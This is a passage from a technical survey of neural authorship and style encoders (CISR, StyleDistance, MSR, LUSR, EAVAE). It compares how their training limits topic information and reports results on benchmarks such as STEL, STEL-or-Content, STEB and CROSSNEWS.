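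However, texts from the same conversation don't always share a topic. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a triplet from CISR's training data in which the anchor and the match both praise a Spider-Man game, while the non-match complains that something has no Android version. The encoder can identify the match by topic alone. Personal facts can also distinguish authors without reflecting their style. For example, if one comment in a thread mentions "my husband" and another mentions "my wife", they almost certainly come from different people.

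CISR also learns from differences that may depend as much on a writer's phone as on their style. When the researchers sorted posts into seven groups by their vectors, 90% of the posts in one group used curly apostrophes, which were almost absent from the other groups.

### Pairs for longer documents

Books and news articles aren't organized into conversations, so *AuthorMix (2026)*, a paper on imitating authors' styles, adapted CISR's method to novels by sorting passages into topic clusters. Each passage's non-match was then a passage from the same cluster by a different author.

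Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, used semantic embeddings to find both kinds of hard pair. For each author, their system SADIRI picks the two documents with the lowest semantic similarity. It drops the author if that similarity exceeds 0.2, which removes about half of the 413,000 available authors. It then fills each batch with authors who have at least one document close to other authors' documents in the batch. SADIRI repeats this grouping every epoch with the vectors it has learned so far, so the batches continue to group authors it currently confuses.

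SADIRI was tested on finding documents by the same author as a query document, either in the same genre as the query (say, board game reviews) or in a different one. The figures are the percentage of queries with a correct document in the top eight results.

| Training pairs | Same genre | Different genre |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Hard negatives only | 71.3 | 31.1 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 66.4 | 36.7 |

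Hard negatives helped in both settings. Hard positives helped across genres but hurt results within a genre, where an author's usual subject is a useful clue. The smaller number of authors doesn't explain the harm, because the same-genre result was still only 65.0 when the researchers raised the similarity limit to 0.9, which kept almost everyone.

### Synthetic paraphrases

Researchers can also generate suitable pairs instead of searching for them. Patel and colleagues chose 40 features of style, including active voice, contractions, emojis, long words, politeness and sarcasm. For each feature, they used GPT-4 to write 100 pairs of sentences, each consisting of a sentence with the feature and a paraphrase without it. Some features, such as articles, are hard to remove entirely, so the paraphrase only has fewer of them. The prompts varied the topic, length, tense, point of view and sentence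 type.

A training triplet for active voice might look like this:

- Anchor: "I repotted the old juniper on Sunday."
- Match: "The committee rejected both proposals."
- Non-match: "The old juniper was repotted by me on Sunday."

The anchor shares nearly all its words with the non-match, but little except the active voice with the match. An encoder that relies on content would therefore wrongly choose the non-match as closer in style. In half of the triplets, the non-match is instead a paraphrase of the match, so that the encoder also learns to compare styles when neither sentence shares the anchor's content. The method yields about 320,000 triplets from only 4,000 pairs of sentences.

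The researchers trained one version of the StyleDistance encoder on these triplets alone. They trained the main version on half synthetic triplets and half CISR's conversation triplets, hoping the real posts would cover writing habits missing from the list of 40.

The synthetic sentences seem good. Human judges agreed with the labels 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paraphrases were as close in meaning as pairs from an existing collection. But GPT-4's output was sometimes repetitive, and because the sentences have at most 30 words, the encoder can't learn from them how people build paragraphs or arguments.

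The larger limitation is that the list of features may omit some that a person's style depends on. Patel and colleagues tested this by removing features from the synthetic training data and measuring whether the encoder still rated texts as similar by style rather than content, on five kinds of style difference. The encoder kept 65% of its improvement over the untrained encoder when they removed the features that directly matched the test, and 50% when they also removed related features. What it learns therefore transfers only partly to styles absent from its training data.

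StyleDistance's list of style features also includes some that are disputed, such as positive sentiment, offensive language and words about thinking or feeling. StyleDistance can therefore treat "The food was wonderful" and "The food was awful" as the same content in two styles.

In *mStyleDistance*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. For each language, they dropped features it lacks, such as articles in Chinese. GPT-4 either wrote the pairs directly in the target language or wrote them in English for machine translation. Native speakers rated samples of both, and direct writing scored higher in every language except Japanese and Hindi. In half of the triplets, the match and the non-match are in a different language from the anchor, so the encoder has to place a formal French sentence close to a formal Korean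 one, for example.

The multilingual data are somewhat weaker. The judges' ratings correctly identified which sentence in a pair had the feature 79% of the time. The encoder still generalized well to new languages, keeping 89% of its improvement on the test of style against content when the training data excluded all the test languages. Its authorship results are harder to assess. The paper reports average AUROCs of 0.64 for Greek and 0.73 for Spanish, ahead of the English encoders, but the individual scores it lists average only 0.51 and 0.62.

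### Whether small changes add up to a style

StyleDistance assumes that small features combine into larger styles. An encoder that can detect contractions, long words and formal tone should recognise professorial writing, even if its training data included none.

Ostheimer, Kloft and Fellenz (2025), in *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings*, tested this idea and got mostly negative results. They trained two general-purpose encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to distinguish small changes, such as moving a sentence into the future tense or adding information. They then fitted a simple classifier to the vectors to recognise broader styles: eight versions of the Bible, Shakespearean and modern English, formal and informal answers, and positive and negative reviews on two websites.

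Training with a contrastive loss reduced accuracy below that of the original encoder in 29 of 30 cases, across two encoders, five datasets and three ways of sampling the training sentences. The training should have helped if small changes add up. On formality, for instance, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.4% to between 78.3% and 86.2%. An ordinary classification loss did better, improving accuracy in six of ten cases.

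This is a bigger problem for the general idea than for StyleDistance. The researchers point out that they contrasted sentences with different content, whereas StyleDistance contrasts paraphrases. Their encoders could therefore learn accidental differences between the two sets of sentences. Each batch also had only 16 sentences in two styles. Since the classification loss often helped, the small changes seem to contain some useful information. The experiment in which StyleDistance lost half of its improvement is better evidence about StyleDistance, and it suggests that small features add up only partly.

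### Hiding content words

Masking hides topic words in the training texts without changing how the texts are paired, so the encoder can't use a word like "bonsai". The simplest version removes all content words and keeps the function words, which Mosteller and Wallace used successfully to identify authors.

Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, found that this works badly for neural encoders. Their method, *probabilistic content masking*, treats the most frequent tokens in the training data as function words and leaves them visible. It hides each of the other tokens with a probability of 20%, making a new random choice each time. The method needs only token counts, so it works in languages that lack good software for grammatical analysis. Later papers call the resulting encoder MSR.

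The researchers compared the methods on English texts. The figures are the percentage of queries for which the right author ranked in the top eight.

| Masking during training | Kinds of source seen in training | New kinds of source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| All words except function words | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Proper nouns only | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| Random content words | 24.7 | 16.2 |

Both fixed rules did worse than no masking. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the encoder is trained on texts with gaps and then applied to complete ones. When Fincke and Boschee replaced content words with their parts of speech, their result across genres also fell, from 22.5% to 19.9%, though masking should have helped most in that setting.

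Random masking helps by about two points. This may be mainly because it varies the training texts, so the encoder can't depend on any single word. It probably doesn't help by hiding the topic. If a post uses "bonsai" five times and each word has a 20% chance of being masked, the chance that all five disappear is about one in 3,000, and the post will still mention pots and pruning. Masking also leaves most content words in place, which is useful because preferring "sofa" to "couch" is part of an author's style.

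MSR was trained on more than 4.5 million authors in 36 languages, with two documents per author. Mixing languages creates a new kind of easy non-match, since any encoder can separate a Georgian text from a Dutch one by language alone. *Language-aware batching* avoids this by filling each batch with texts in a single language. It raised the top-eight result from 49.8% to 56.0% on the non-English languages used in training and from 32.8% to 39.2% on new ones. On familiar English sources, the result fell slightly, from 20.5% to 19.9%.

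The loss printed in the paper differs from LUAR's only in leaving the match out of the sum in the denominator. As a result, it doesn't level off at zero once the match scores well above the non-matches, and training keeps pushing the non-matches away. This would make the choice of non-matches matter even more, because some of the training would go toward pushing away easy ones.

A single model trained on all the languages did better than separate models for each language in 21 of 22 non-English languages, by 4.85 points on average. Languages with few authors gained the most, including Kazakh and Georgian, which each gained more than 15 points. However, all the non-English text comes from Wikipedia, where some articles in smaller languages are duplicates or were written by bots. The results don't show how well MSR would recognise who wrote other kinds of text, such as Georgian novels.

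### Undoing a paraphrase

In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) define style as "those features which a paraphrase changes". They train their encoder, LUSR, to help a language model undo paraphrases, and the training doesn't require author labels.

Take the commuter's message, "train stuck AGAIN, gonna be late!! start w/o me". A language model, Mistral-7B, might paraphrase it as "The train has stopped again, so I will be late. Please start without me." A second language model, Llama-3.2-1B, then has to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase. The meaning is there, but the capitals, the double exclamation mark and the abbreviations are gone. The second model therefore gets two hints, both computed from the original message. One is a semantic vector from SBERT and the other is LUSR's style vector.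 For a text t with paraphrase P(t), the input is

X = [Wₛeₛ ; Wₗeₗ ; E(P(t))]

Here eₛ is the style vector, eₗ is the semantic vector, and E(P(t)) is the sequence of token vectors for the paraphrase. The matrices Wₛ and Wₗ convert eₛ and eₗ to the size the language model expects, and the semicolons mean the parts are joined into one sequence. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log probability of each token of the original, given X and the tokens before it.

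Training adjusts LUSR, the two matrices, and a small set of weights added to the language model, while SBERT stays frozen. SBERT and the paraphrase already supply the meaning, so LUSR gains little by repeating it and can reduce the loss more by encoding the capitals and exclamation marks. If SBERT were trained too, it might start to encode some of the style, leaving less for LUSR to learn.

An ablation (an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system) supports this design. When LUSR had five examples for detecting machine-written text, its AUROC(1) was 96 with SBERT frozen and 91 without. With one example, the scores were 69 and 66. Replacing the paraphraser had less effect. With five examples, LUSR also scored 96 using Llama-3.2-3B and scored 93 using Ministral-8B.

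The training data consist of 1,010,944 Reddit posts, 16 from each of 63,184 authors. The training objective doesn't use author labels, but they played a part in choosing the posts. To get a varied sample, the researchers grouped authors by their vectors from LUAR, a model trained on author labels, and drew from every group. They think any sensible way of grouping authors would work, which is plausible, but they don't report testing it.

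Training does not penalize LUSR for encoding content. LUSR receives the entire original text, so it will encode anything that helps reconstruct that text. Suppose the paraphraser turns "the 7:42 to Leeds" into "the morning train" and SBERT's vector doesn't preserve the exact time either. Then only LUSR can supply "7:42", and training rewards it for doing so. The researchers acknowledge that what counts as non-semantic depends on SBERT, and that the paraphraser's own tendencies affect the result. If the paraphraser never changed contractions, for example, LUSR would learn little about them.

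### Separate vectors for style and content

The methods so far produce one vector and try to keep content out of it. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate vector for content. Its system, EAVAE, is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into random vectors and reconstruct the input from them.

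The first stage is ordinary contrastive training, on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. For each document, a keyword search finds non-matches that use similar words. The second stage begins with two encoders, the style encoder from the first stage and an existing semantic encoder for content. For each document, each encoder outputs an average and a spread, and the system draws a random vector from that distribution. A language model then does two jobs:

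- It reconstructs the document from the style vector and the content vector.
- It acts as a discriminator. It compares two style vectors and decides whether they have the same author, or compares two content vectors and decides whether they have the same topic. It also writes an explanation of each decision.

The second stage uses 132,000 pairs of documents, selected to be by one author on different topics or by different authors on similar topics. Another language model, QwQ-32B, wrote the explanations from which the discriminator learns. The total loss is

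loss = reconstruction loss + 0.1 × (style KL + content KL) + 0.5 × discriminator loss

Each KL (Kullback–Leibler) term penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from a standard bell curve, which limits how much information the vector can hold.

The mathematics guarantees less than the separation by design that the paper describes. It assumes that the style and content vectors are independent *given the document*, which means only that the system draws them separately. Both encoders take the whole document as input, so both could encode its topic. The discriminator's loss rewards style vectors for revealing the author and content vectors for revealing the topic, but it doesn't penalise style vectors that also reveal the topic. The hard pairs are the main pressure against encoding topic in the style vectors, as in CISR and SADIRI.

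The second stage nevertheless helps. The researchers tested variants of EAVAE on five kinds of document, including board game reviews and news articles. (Both measures are multiplied by 100.)

| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Right author in top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.3 | 72.2 |
| First stage only | 41.2 | 52.7 |
| One shared encoder | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| No discriminator | 45.4 | 66.0 |
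| Discriminator without explanations | 45.5 | 65.4 |
| No fixed wording in the prompts | 43.3 | 66.1 |

Man and colleagues conclude that the separate encoders are the most important component. This is true on the top-eight measure, but removing the fixed wording from the language model's prompts lowers mean reciprocal rank by 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 for merging the encoders. Using a discriminator that gives only a verdict works no better than using none, so the discriminator's benefit seems to come from its written explanations.

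The explanations are less useful as evidence of what the style vector contains. In the paper's example, EAVAE correctly classifies two recipe reviews as having the same author. Its explanation cites their informal tone, but also that both include suggested changes to a recipe, a promise to make the dish again and a closing note beginning "Made for". These last three features are partly conventions of a recipe website. The language model has also learned to write explanations that sound like QwQ-32B's, and a plausible explanation may not describe the features that led to the decision.

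*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* also uses separate vectors and a reconstruction loss. In its experiment on news headlines, the style vector mostly captured the grammatical skeleton of a sentence. Headlines with the same skeleton probably share a style, but headlines with different skeletons can share one too. Separating the vectors reserves one for style, but the training examples determine which features that vector captures.

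### What each method counts as style

Each of these encoders learns whatever features remain useful once its training has made content less useful, rather than learning from a linguist's definition of style.

| Encoder | How training limits content | What counts as style | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISR | Non-matches come from the same conversation | Whatever distinguishes people in one conversation | Conversations staying on topic |
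| StyleDistance | Non-matches are often paraphrases of the anchor | 40 listed features, plus habits from CISR's data | GPT-4's understanding of each feature |
| MSR | Rare words disappear at random | Author habits that survive missing words | Rare words being content words |
| LUSR | SBERT and the paraphrase supply the meaning | Whatever a paraphrase changes | The paraphraser and SBERT |
| EAVAE | Hard pairs, and a separate content vector | Whatever an author keeps when the topic changes | The semantic encoder that selects the pairs |

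These definitions can classify the same habit differently. Grieve's columnist, for example, makes every point by telling a story. CISR and EAVAE can treat the storytelling as style, because it persists from column to column and distinguishes the writer from colleagues. LUSR should mostly exclude it, because paraphrasing a story leaves the storytelling intact. StyleDistance doesn't include storytelling in its list of features, though it may detect the past tense and personal pronouns.

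CISR, MSR and EAVAE are trained to pull together any two texts by the same person, which presumes that each author has one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Consistent yet Contextual*. They studied 40,000 writers of Reddit comments, books, emails and Wikipedia pages, and represented each writer's documents by one or more clusters of style vectors, choosing the number that best predicted other documents by that writer. One cluster was best for only 21% of writers, two to four for 61%, and five or more for 18%.

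Some of those clusters may reflect topics rather than styles. Yadav and colleagues think topic is unlikely to explain the result, because using several clusters also improved attribution with vectors from SADIRI and StyleDistance, which are designed to exclude topic. This is reasonable evidence, though neither encoder excludes topic completely. If most people do have several styles, hard positives have a drawback, because they train the encoder to ignore real differences between an author's styles, such as the commuter's change of register.

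The next table compares the encoders on two authorship tasks, verification and retrieval. The verification scores come from the paper in which Rivera Soto and colleagues introduced LUSR. The retrieval scores come from the *STEB* benchmark, also by Rivera Soto and colleagues, and don't include LUSR.

| Encoder | Verification (AUROC) | Retrieval (mean reciprocal rank × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 78 | 75.7 |
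| LUSR | 74 | – |
| MSR | 73 | 63.5 |
| StyleDistance | 73 | 49.6 |
| CISR | 70 | 45.9 |

LUAR, which does the least to control topic, ranks first on both verification and retrieval. LUSR ranks second on verification, even though it was trained without author labels. The four encoders that try to limit content have similar verification scores, although they define style differently, but their retrieval scores vary widely.

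Topic probably explains part of LUAR's lead in retrieval. E5, a semantic encoder, scores 49.9 on the same task, slightly more than StyleDistance, so a text's subject evidently helps to identify its author in these collections. An encoder that ignores the subject does not use this information, but the subject would not help to decide which of two bonsai growers wrote an anonymous post about bonsai.

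## Testing whether the vectors still carry topic

*Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* tested encoders trained to recognise authors by hiding content words in some experiments and paraphrasing the texts in others. An encoder that still recognises authors without their content words must be using something else. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the content, so an encoder that stops recognising authors after a paraphrase must have been using the wording. The paper concluded that these encoders are sensitive to style.

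Such experiments can show that an encoder uses style, but not that it ignores topic. Wang describes an experiment on Amazon reviews in which a verification model given only content words had an F1 score of 0.795, and a model given text with the content words masked scored 0.786. Since either kind of word was enough by itself, the success of one model does not show whether an encoder with access to both would rely on topic.

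An encoder can score well on retrieval or verification by recognising either an author's style or subject. To tell which it used, researchers have built tests in which style and subject point to different answers, or in which subject gives no clue to the answer.

### STEL and STEL-or-Content

STEL, which Anna Wegmann and Dong Nguyen introduced in 2021, tests whether a vector contains information about style. Each item has two anchor sentences that give the same content in different styles, and two test sentences that do the same with other content. For example:

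- Anchor 1: "train stuck again, gonna be late"
- Anchor 2: "My train has stopped again, so I shall be late."
- Sentence A: "The juniper requires a larger pot."
- Sentence B: "juniper needs a bigger pot lol"

The encoder has to match each sentence to the anchor in the same style, so the correct pairs are anchor 1 with B and anchor 2 with A. Content doesn't help, because neither sentence is about trains.

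The paper that introduced CISR turned this into a harder test. In STEL-or-Content, Wegmann and colleagues keep one anchor and offer two candidates, one that matches its style and one that matches its content:

- Anchor: "train stuck again, gonna be late"
- Same style: "juniper needs a bigger pot lol"
- Same content: "My train has stopped again, so I shall be late."

The encoder passes if it places the anchor closer to the informal sentence about the juniper.

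A simple model explains how an encoder can pass STEL and fail STEL-or-Content. Suppose the similarity of two sentences is 0.6 if they share only their content, 0.1 if they share only their style and 0 if they share neither. In the STEL item, the right matching has a total similarity of 0.2 and the wrong one has 0, so the encoder passes. In the STEL-or-Content item, the right candidate scores 0.1 and the wrong one scores 0.6, so it fails. Passing STEL requires only that style counts for something, while passing STEL-or-Content requires that it counts for more than content. (Even the second test doesn't require a vector free of content. An encoder that gave 0.5 for style and 0.4 for content would pass every item.)

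In June 2026, Rivera Soto and colleagues published both scores for LUSR and four other encoders. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over several kinds of style difference.

| Encoder | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 82 | 5 |
| MSR | 82 | 6 |
| CISR | 78 | 24 |
| StyleDistance | 85 | 30 |
| LUSR | 84 | 25 |

All five encoders clearly represent style, and their STEL scores are similar. Random guessing would score 50 on either test, but even StyleDistance matches texts by content rather than style in 70% of the STEL-or-Content items, and LUAR and MSR do so almost every time. The language model RoBERTa showed much the same pattern in the 2022 experiments before any training in style, scoring 80 on STEL and 5 on STEL-or-Content. MSR's masking of random content words therefore seems to do very little to stop content from dominating the vector.

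Some items are very hard because they set a whole sentence of shared words against a style change as small as "isn't" for "is not". Training with CISR's method gave 99% accuracy on the STEL items about contractions, but only 4% on the corresponding STEL-or-Content items. Accuracy on the STEL-or-Content items about formality was much higher, at 69%.

This also probably explains why CISR scores 24 here but 42 in its own 2022 paper. That paper weighted every item equally, and 1,630 of the 1,830 items were about formality or complexity, the two kinds of style on which CISR did best. Weighting the four kinds equally would have given a score of 25.

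Wegmann and colleagues point out two other problems. STEL guarantees only that one sentence in a pair is more formal than the other. If the anchor is only slightly informal, its formal paraphrase may be closer to it in style than a sentence full of slang, in which case the answer scored as wrong is correct. An encoder could also score well by treating shared content as a sign of *different* style, so they recommend using the test only alongside others.

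### Forty models on one benchmark

The *STEB* benchmark, also from June 2026, combines such tests with many others. Rivera Soto and colleagues evaluated 40 models, including style encoders, semantic encoders, general language models and simple counts of linguistic features. There are five tasks:

- *Clustering* sorts texts into groups, for instance by genre or period.
- *Pair classification* decides whether two texts belong together, as in authorship verification.
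- *Order alignment* generalises STEL by arranging texts in the same stylistic order as a reference set. A harder version adds a distractor with the same content as the reference texts, as in STEL-or-Content.
- *Retrieval* looks for other texts by the same author.
- *Probing* tests which linguistic features a simple classifier can read off the vector, a subject for the next section.

The benchmark has two overall scores because researchers disagree about what style is. The *operational* score averages results by task across the 96 datasets that the field happens to use, 58 of which concern authorship. It first averages datasets that rank the models similarly, so that near-duplicates don't dominate. The *definitional* score follows the definition of style in Wegmann's 2026 survey. One third measures how well a model recognises the styles of different objects of study, such as people, dialects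 and genres. Another third measures sensitivity to linguistic features, and the last third measures content independence, using the tests with distractors.

| Model | Type | Operational | Definitional |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD | Style | 50.8 | 43.6 |
| STAR | Style | 50.8 | 44.9 |
| LUAR-MUD | Style | 50.7 | 44.1 |
| StyleDistance | Style | 49.3 | 56.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | General language model | 48.7 | 45.8 |
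| MSR | Style | 48.1 | 42.7 |
| CISR | Style | 45.6 | 48.6 |
| E5-large | Semantic | 41.8 | 38.0 |
| Function words | Counts | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Semantic | 34.7 | 38.9 |

(Both scores average several different measures, so they are useful for ranking models but mean little in themselves.)

No encoder is best on every measure. The top three on the operational score are practically tied, but their strengths differ. LUAR-CRUD is more than ten points ahead of STAR on retrieval, while STAR is six points ahead on clustering. StyleDistance has the highest definitional score, and almost all of its lead over LUAR-CRUD comes from content independence, where it scores 44 and LUAR-CRUD scores 11. The choice between the two scores therefore depends largely on whether an encoder should lose points for using content.

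StyleDistance has an advantage here because its training data include two of the eleven datasets used to measure content independence and one of the seven used to measure linguistic features. Without these datasets, its lead over CISR on content independence shrinks from 12 points to about two, though the order of the top models stays the same. Other encoders may have similar advantages, because researchers often train and test on different parts of the same collections.

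A vector that represents very little of anything can also score well on content independence, because content doesn't dominate it. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with no training in style, scores 29, close to CISR's 32 and far above LUAR, but it is near the bottom on clustering, verification and retrieval.

The gap between style and semantic encoders is clearer than the ranking within either group. On the operational score, every style encoder except mStyleDistance and LISA (an older system with interpretable dimensions) beats the best semantic encoder. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading models on the standard benchmark for general-purpose embeddings, does worse than a plain count of function words. DeBERTa and similar language models, which learn by filling in hidden words or spotting replaced ones, beat every semantic encoder without further training. Training a model to match texts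 by meaning may well remove stylistic information it had before.

### Verification when topic is no help

The *STEB* tests on neighbouring passages, which showed LUAR-CRUD's reliance on topic, come in easy, medium and hard versions. In the hard version topic is no guide. (Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the hard pairs inconsistently, once as sharing no content and once as having the most overlap in topic. On either description, topic can't identify the author.)

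The table gives AUROC, multiplied by 100.

| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 88.9 | 73.4 | 56.0 |
| STAR | 88.4 | 76.0 | 58.3 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 86.6 | 75.9 | 61.2 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 69.2 | 62.2 |
| Jina v3 (semantic) | 88.8 | 68.9 | 44.8 |

The ranking of the style encoders nearly reverses. MSR drops from first to last, and CISR and StyleDistance overtake LUAR and STAR. CISR's lead over LUAR is convincing because the hard test sets each contain thousands of pairs, but StyleDistance is only one point ahead of LUAR.

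Like E5, the semantic encoder Jina v3 does well on the easy version. On the hard version it scores below 50, which means passages by different authors tend to be slightly more similar in content than passages by the same author. Such pairs push an encoder that relies on content toward the wrong answer, which may also explain some of LUAR's decline.

Even CISR's score of 65.6 is too low to justify accusing someone based on one comparison. But the passages are single paragraphs or sentences, and longer samples would help.

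### Masking, rewriting and speech

Another way to test for topic is to alter the texts. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* hid content words in some experiments and paraphrased the texts in others. An encoder that still recognises authors without their content words must be using something else. Paraphrasing keeps the content, so an encoder that stops recognising authors after a paraphrase must have been using the wording. The paper concluded that encoders trained to recognise authors are sensitive to style.

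Such experiments can show that an encoder uses style, but not that it ignores topic. In an experiment Wang describes on Amazon reviews, a verification model that saw only content words scored 0.795 on the F1 measure of accuracy, and a model with the content words masked scored 0.786. Either kind of word was enough, so the masked model's score does not show whether an encoder with access to both would rely on topic.

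Rewriting has a similar limitation. Wang cites a study in which a language model heavily rewrote texts before LUAR tried to attribute them. Accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but didn't fall on a collection of Reuters articles. Each Reuters journalist covers a fixed beat, so the researchers concluded that LUAR was identifying the writers by topic. The same encoder can depend mainly on wording in one collection and on topic in another.

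Researchers can control the topic without altering any words by comparing speakers who discuss the same thing in conversation. In 2024, Cristina Aggazzotti and colleagues applied authorship models trained on writing to human transcripts of speech. According to Wang, the models did surprisingly well in some settings, but markedly worse as the researchers controlled the topic more tightly. Transcribed speech is a severe test for these models because the transcriber chooses the punctuation and spelling.

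A later study by Aggazzotti and Elizabeth Allyn Smith was more encouraging. It tested a combination of interpretable features on 11,699 telephone conversations. AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when same-speaker pairs came from different conversations and different-speaker pairs discussed the same topic. Speakers seem to have habits that persist across subjects, whether or not a given encoder picks them up.

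Wang also warns that a "cross-topic" label doesn't guarantee that a dataset controls for topic. On one benchmark with that label, a model that used only content words reached an AUROC of 0.95.

### From news articles to tweets

A change of genre can be harder than a change of topic because it often also alters a text's length, formality and purpose. For *CROSSNEWS*, Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) collected news articles and Twitter posts by the same journalists. Their test set has 500 journalists from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*, with 100 articles and 100 tweets per journalist.

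They retrained LUAR and other systems on a separate, larger set of journalists and tested authorship verification, joining tweets into texts of at least 500 characters. The figures are percentages of correct answers, where guessing gives 50. For the n-gram classifier and LUAR, the training pairs were of the same kind as the test pairs.

| Method | Two articles | Two sets of tweets | Article and tweets |
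|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 69.5 | 69.4 | 55.8 |
| LUAR | 73.7 | 72.9 | 67.8 |
| SELMA | 85.8 | 66.1 | 78.5 |

Across genres, the n-gram classifier is little better than guessing. Its most important features for tweets include hashtags, exclamation marks and "@" signs, which are little use in a news article. LUAR keeps more of its accuracy, but it needs training pairs that also cross genres. When trained only on pairs of articles, it gets 59.8% of the cross-genre pairs right.

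SELMA, Ma and colleagues' own method, gives a large general-purpose encoder the instruction "Retrieve stylistically similar text", with no further training. It leads across genres, but it may be matching tweets to articles by subject rather than style, because 97.6% of the journalists write mainly on one topic. A sports reporter's tweets, for example, are likely to be about sport.

A second experiment partly tests this. Ma and colleagues compared 75 journalists on mixed topics with 75 who wrote mainly about global politics. On attributing articles, SELMA's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 52.2% on the single topic, as expected if it had been using topic. LUAR's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 43.1%, and the n-gram classifier's rose from 45.6% to 65.8%. The researchers suggest that a narrower shared vocabulary makes each writer's habitual phrases stand out. However, the two groups contain different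 journalists, and some groups are easier to tell apart than others.

In verification, by contrast, LUAR's accuracy on pairs of tweets dropped from 72.9% to 61.8% when all the tweets were about global politics. The best method on tweets, a prompted LLaMA-3 model, dropped from 84.9% to 65.9%. A shared topic is easy to mistake for a shared author when there are only two short texts to compare, whereas attribution can draw on many known documents for each candidate.

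*CROSSNEWS* can't show whether content-independent training helps across genres, because its retrained version of CISR (which it confusingly calls "STEL") labelled nearly every pair as different authors and did little better than guessing even within a genre. Fincke and Boschee's experiment, in which hard positives improved retrieval across genres, is better evidence.

### How the protocol changes the ranking

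Two careful evaluations can rank the same encoders differently on the same texts. *STEB* includes 13 verification datasets in Dutch, Greek and Spanish, which Kim and colleagues had earlier used to evaluate MSR. Some of the texts are longer than the encoders accept. Kim and colleagues cut each text off at a fixed length, while *STEB* splits it into chunks and averages their vectors. Rivera Soto and colleagues tried both methods. These are the average AUROCs, multiplied by 100:

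| Encoder | Average of chunks | Text cut short |
|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | 72.4 | 58.4 |
| CISR | 70.1 | 60.3 |
| LUAR-MUD | 69.5 | 58.5 |
| MSR | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| mStyleDistance | 59.9 | 56.9 |

MSR leads by seven points when the texts are truncated. With averaging over chunks, StyleDistance comes first and CISR second, although both were trained only on English. Compared with averaging, truncation lowers the scores of the three English encoders by 10 to 14 points and those of the two multilingual encoders by two or three. One likely reason is that an encoder designed for English splits Greek words into many small pieces, so it reaches its token limit after much less text.

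Averaging seems the better test for anyone who has the whole document, because it uses all the text. Cutting the texts short is closer to what an analyst faces with only a few paragraphs, and there MSR's multilingual training may help. The claim that one encoder is "better on other languages" is incomplete without the test protocol.

The top scores are also close together. LUAR-CRUD, which the comparison of protocols leaves out, scores 72.4 with averaging, level with StyleDistance, and DeBERTa-v3-large beats both with 74.0. On author retrieval in French, Italian, Polish and Spanish, weighted n-gram counts have a mean reciprocal rank of 38.5 (multiplied by 100), behind StyleDistance (44.5) but ahead of MSR (28.4) and both versions of LUAR. It is hard to conclude from these results that anyone has found a good way to train a multilingual style encoder.

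### Is topic contamination or evidence?

One view is that topic information in a style vector is contamination. If an encoder recognises a bonsai grower by the word "bonsai", it will miss the grower's posts about politics and confuse the grower with other members of a bonsai forum. The vector is also misleading for tasks that depend on style alone, such as checking whether a rewritten text has kept its author's voice.

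The opposite view is that people's interests are facts about them, so it would be odd to throw away useful evidence. Alipoormolabashi, Patel and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution*, give some idea of how much accuracy this might lose. They measured how often, as a percentage, the right author appeared in the top eight results among 111,396 Reddit users, 9,000 bloggers and 20,000 writers of fan fiction.

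| Encoder | Reddit | Blogs | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 82 | 97 | 53 |
| SBERT (semantic) | 15 | 61 | 28 |
| StyleDistance | 9 | 68 | 16 |
| CISR | 8 | 45 | 9 |

On Reddit and fan fiction, SBERT, which mainly represents meaning, finds more authors than either of the encoders designed to exclude meaning. But topic alone can't explain LUAR's large lead on Reddit, because SBERT would then score much higher than 15%. LUAR also trained on whole episodes of posts by a million authors, while CISR trained on single posts by about 195,000. None of these comparisons isolates topic, so how much removing it hurts author identification remains unclear.

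The boundary between topic and style is also unclear. An encoder that ignored all content words would miss habits such as an author's preference for "sofa" over "couch".

Whether topic is good evidence depends on who the other candidates are. Suppose the bonsai grower mentions bonsai in 80% of posts, and the average Reddit user does so in 0.1%. An anonymous post about bonsai is then 800 times as likely to come from the grower as from a random user, so a search of all of Reddit should use the topic. But if the other candidates belong to a bonsai forum and also mention bonsai in 80% of their posts, the ratio is 1 and the topic doesn't help identify which of them wrote it. LUAR may give a high similarity in both cases, and you can't tell from the score how much of it came from the topic.

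Vectors that still carry topic are most misleading when an investigator has already used the topic to find the suspects. If the police search a bonsai forum because a threatening letter mentions bonsai, every suspect's posts will resemble the letter in content, and treating a high similarity score as new evidence would partly count the same clue twice. An encoder such as CISR is more suitable than LUAR in this case, although LUAR is better for searching a large and varied collection.

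## Which linguistic features and registers the vectors encode

Topic accounts for only part of what a style vector contains, and the rest must come from how the text is written. Researchers study what else the vector contains by testing what they can predict from the whole vector.

### Probing a frozen encoder

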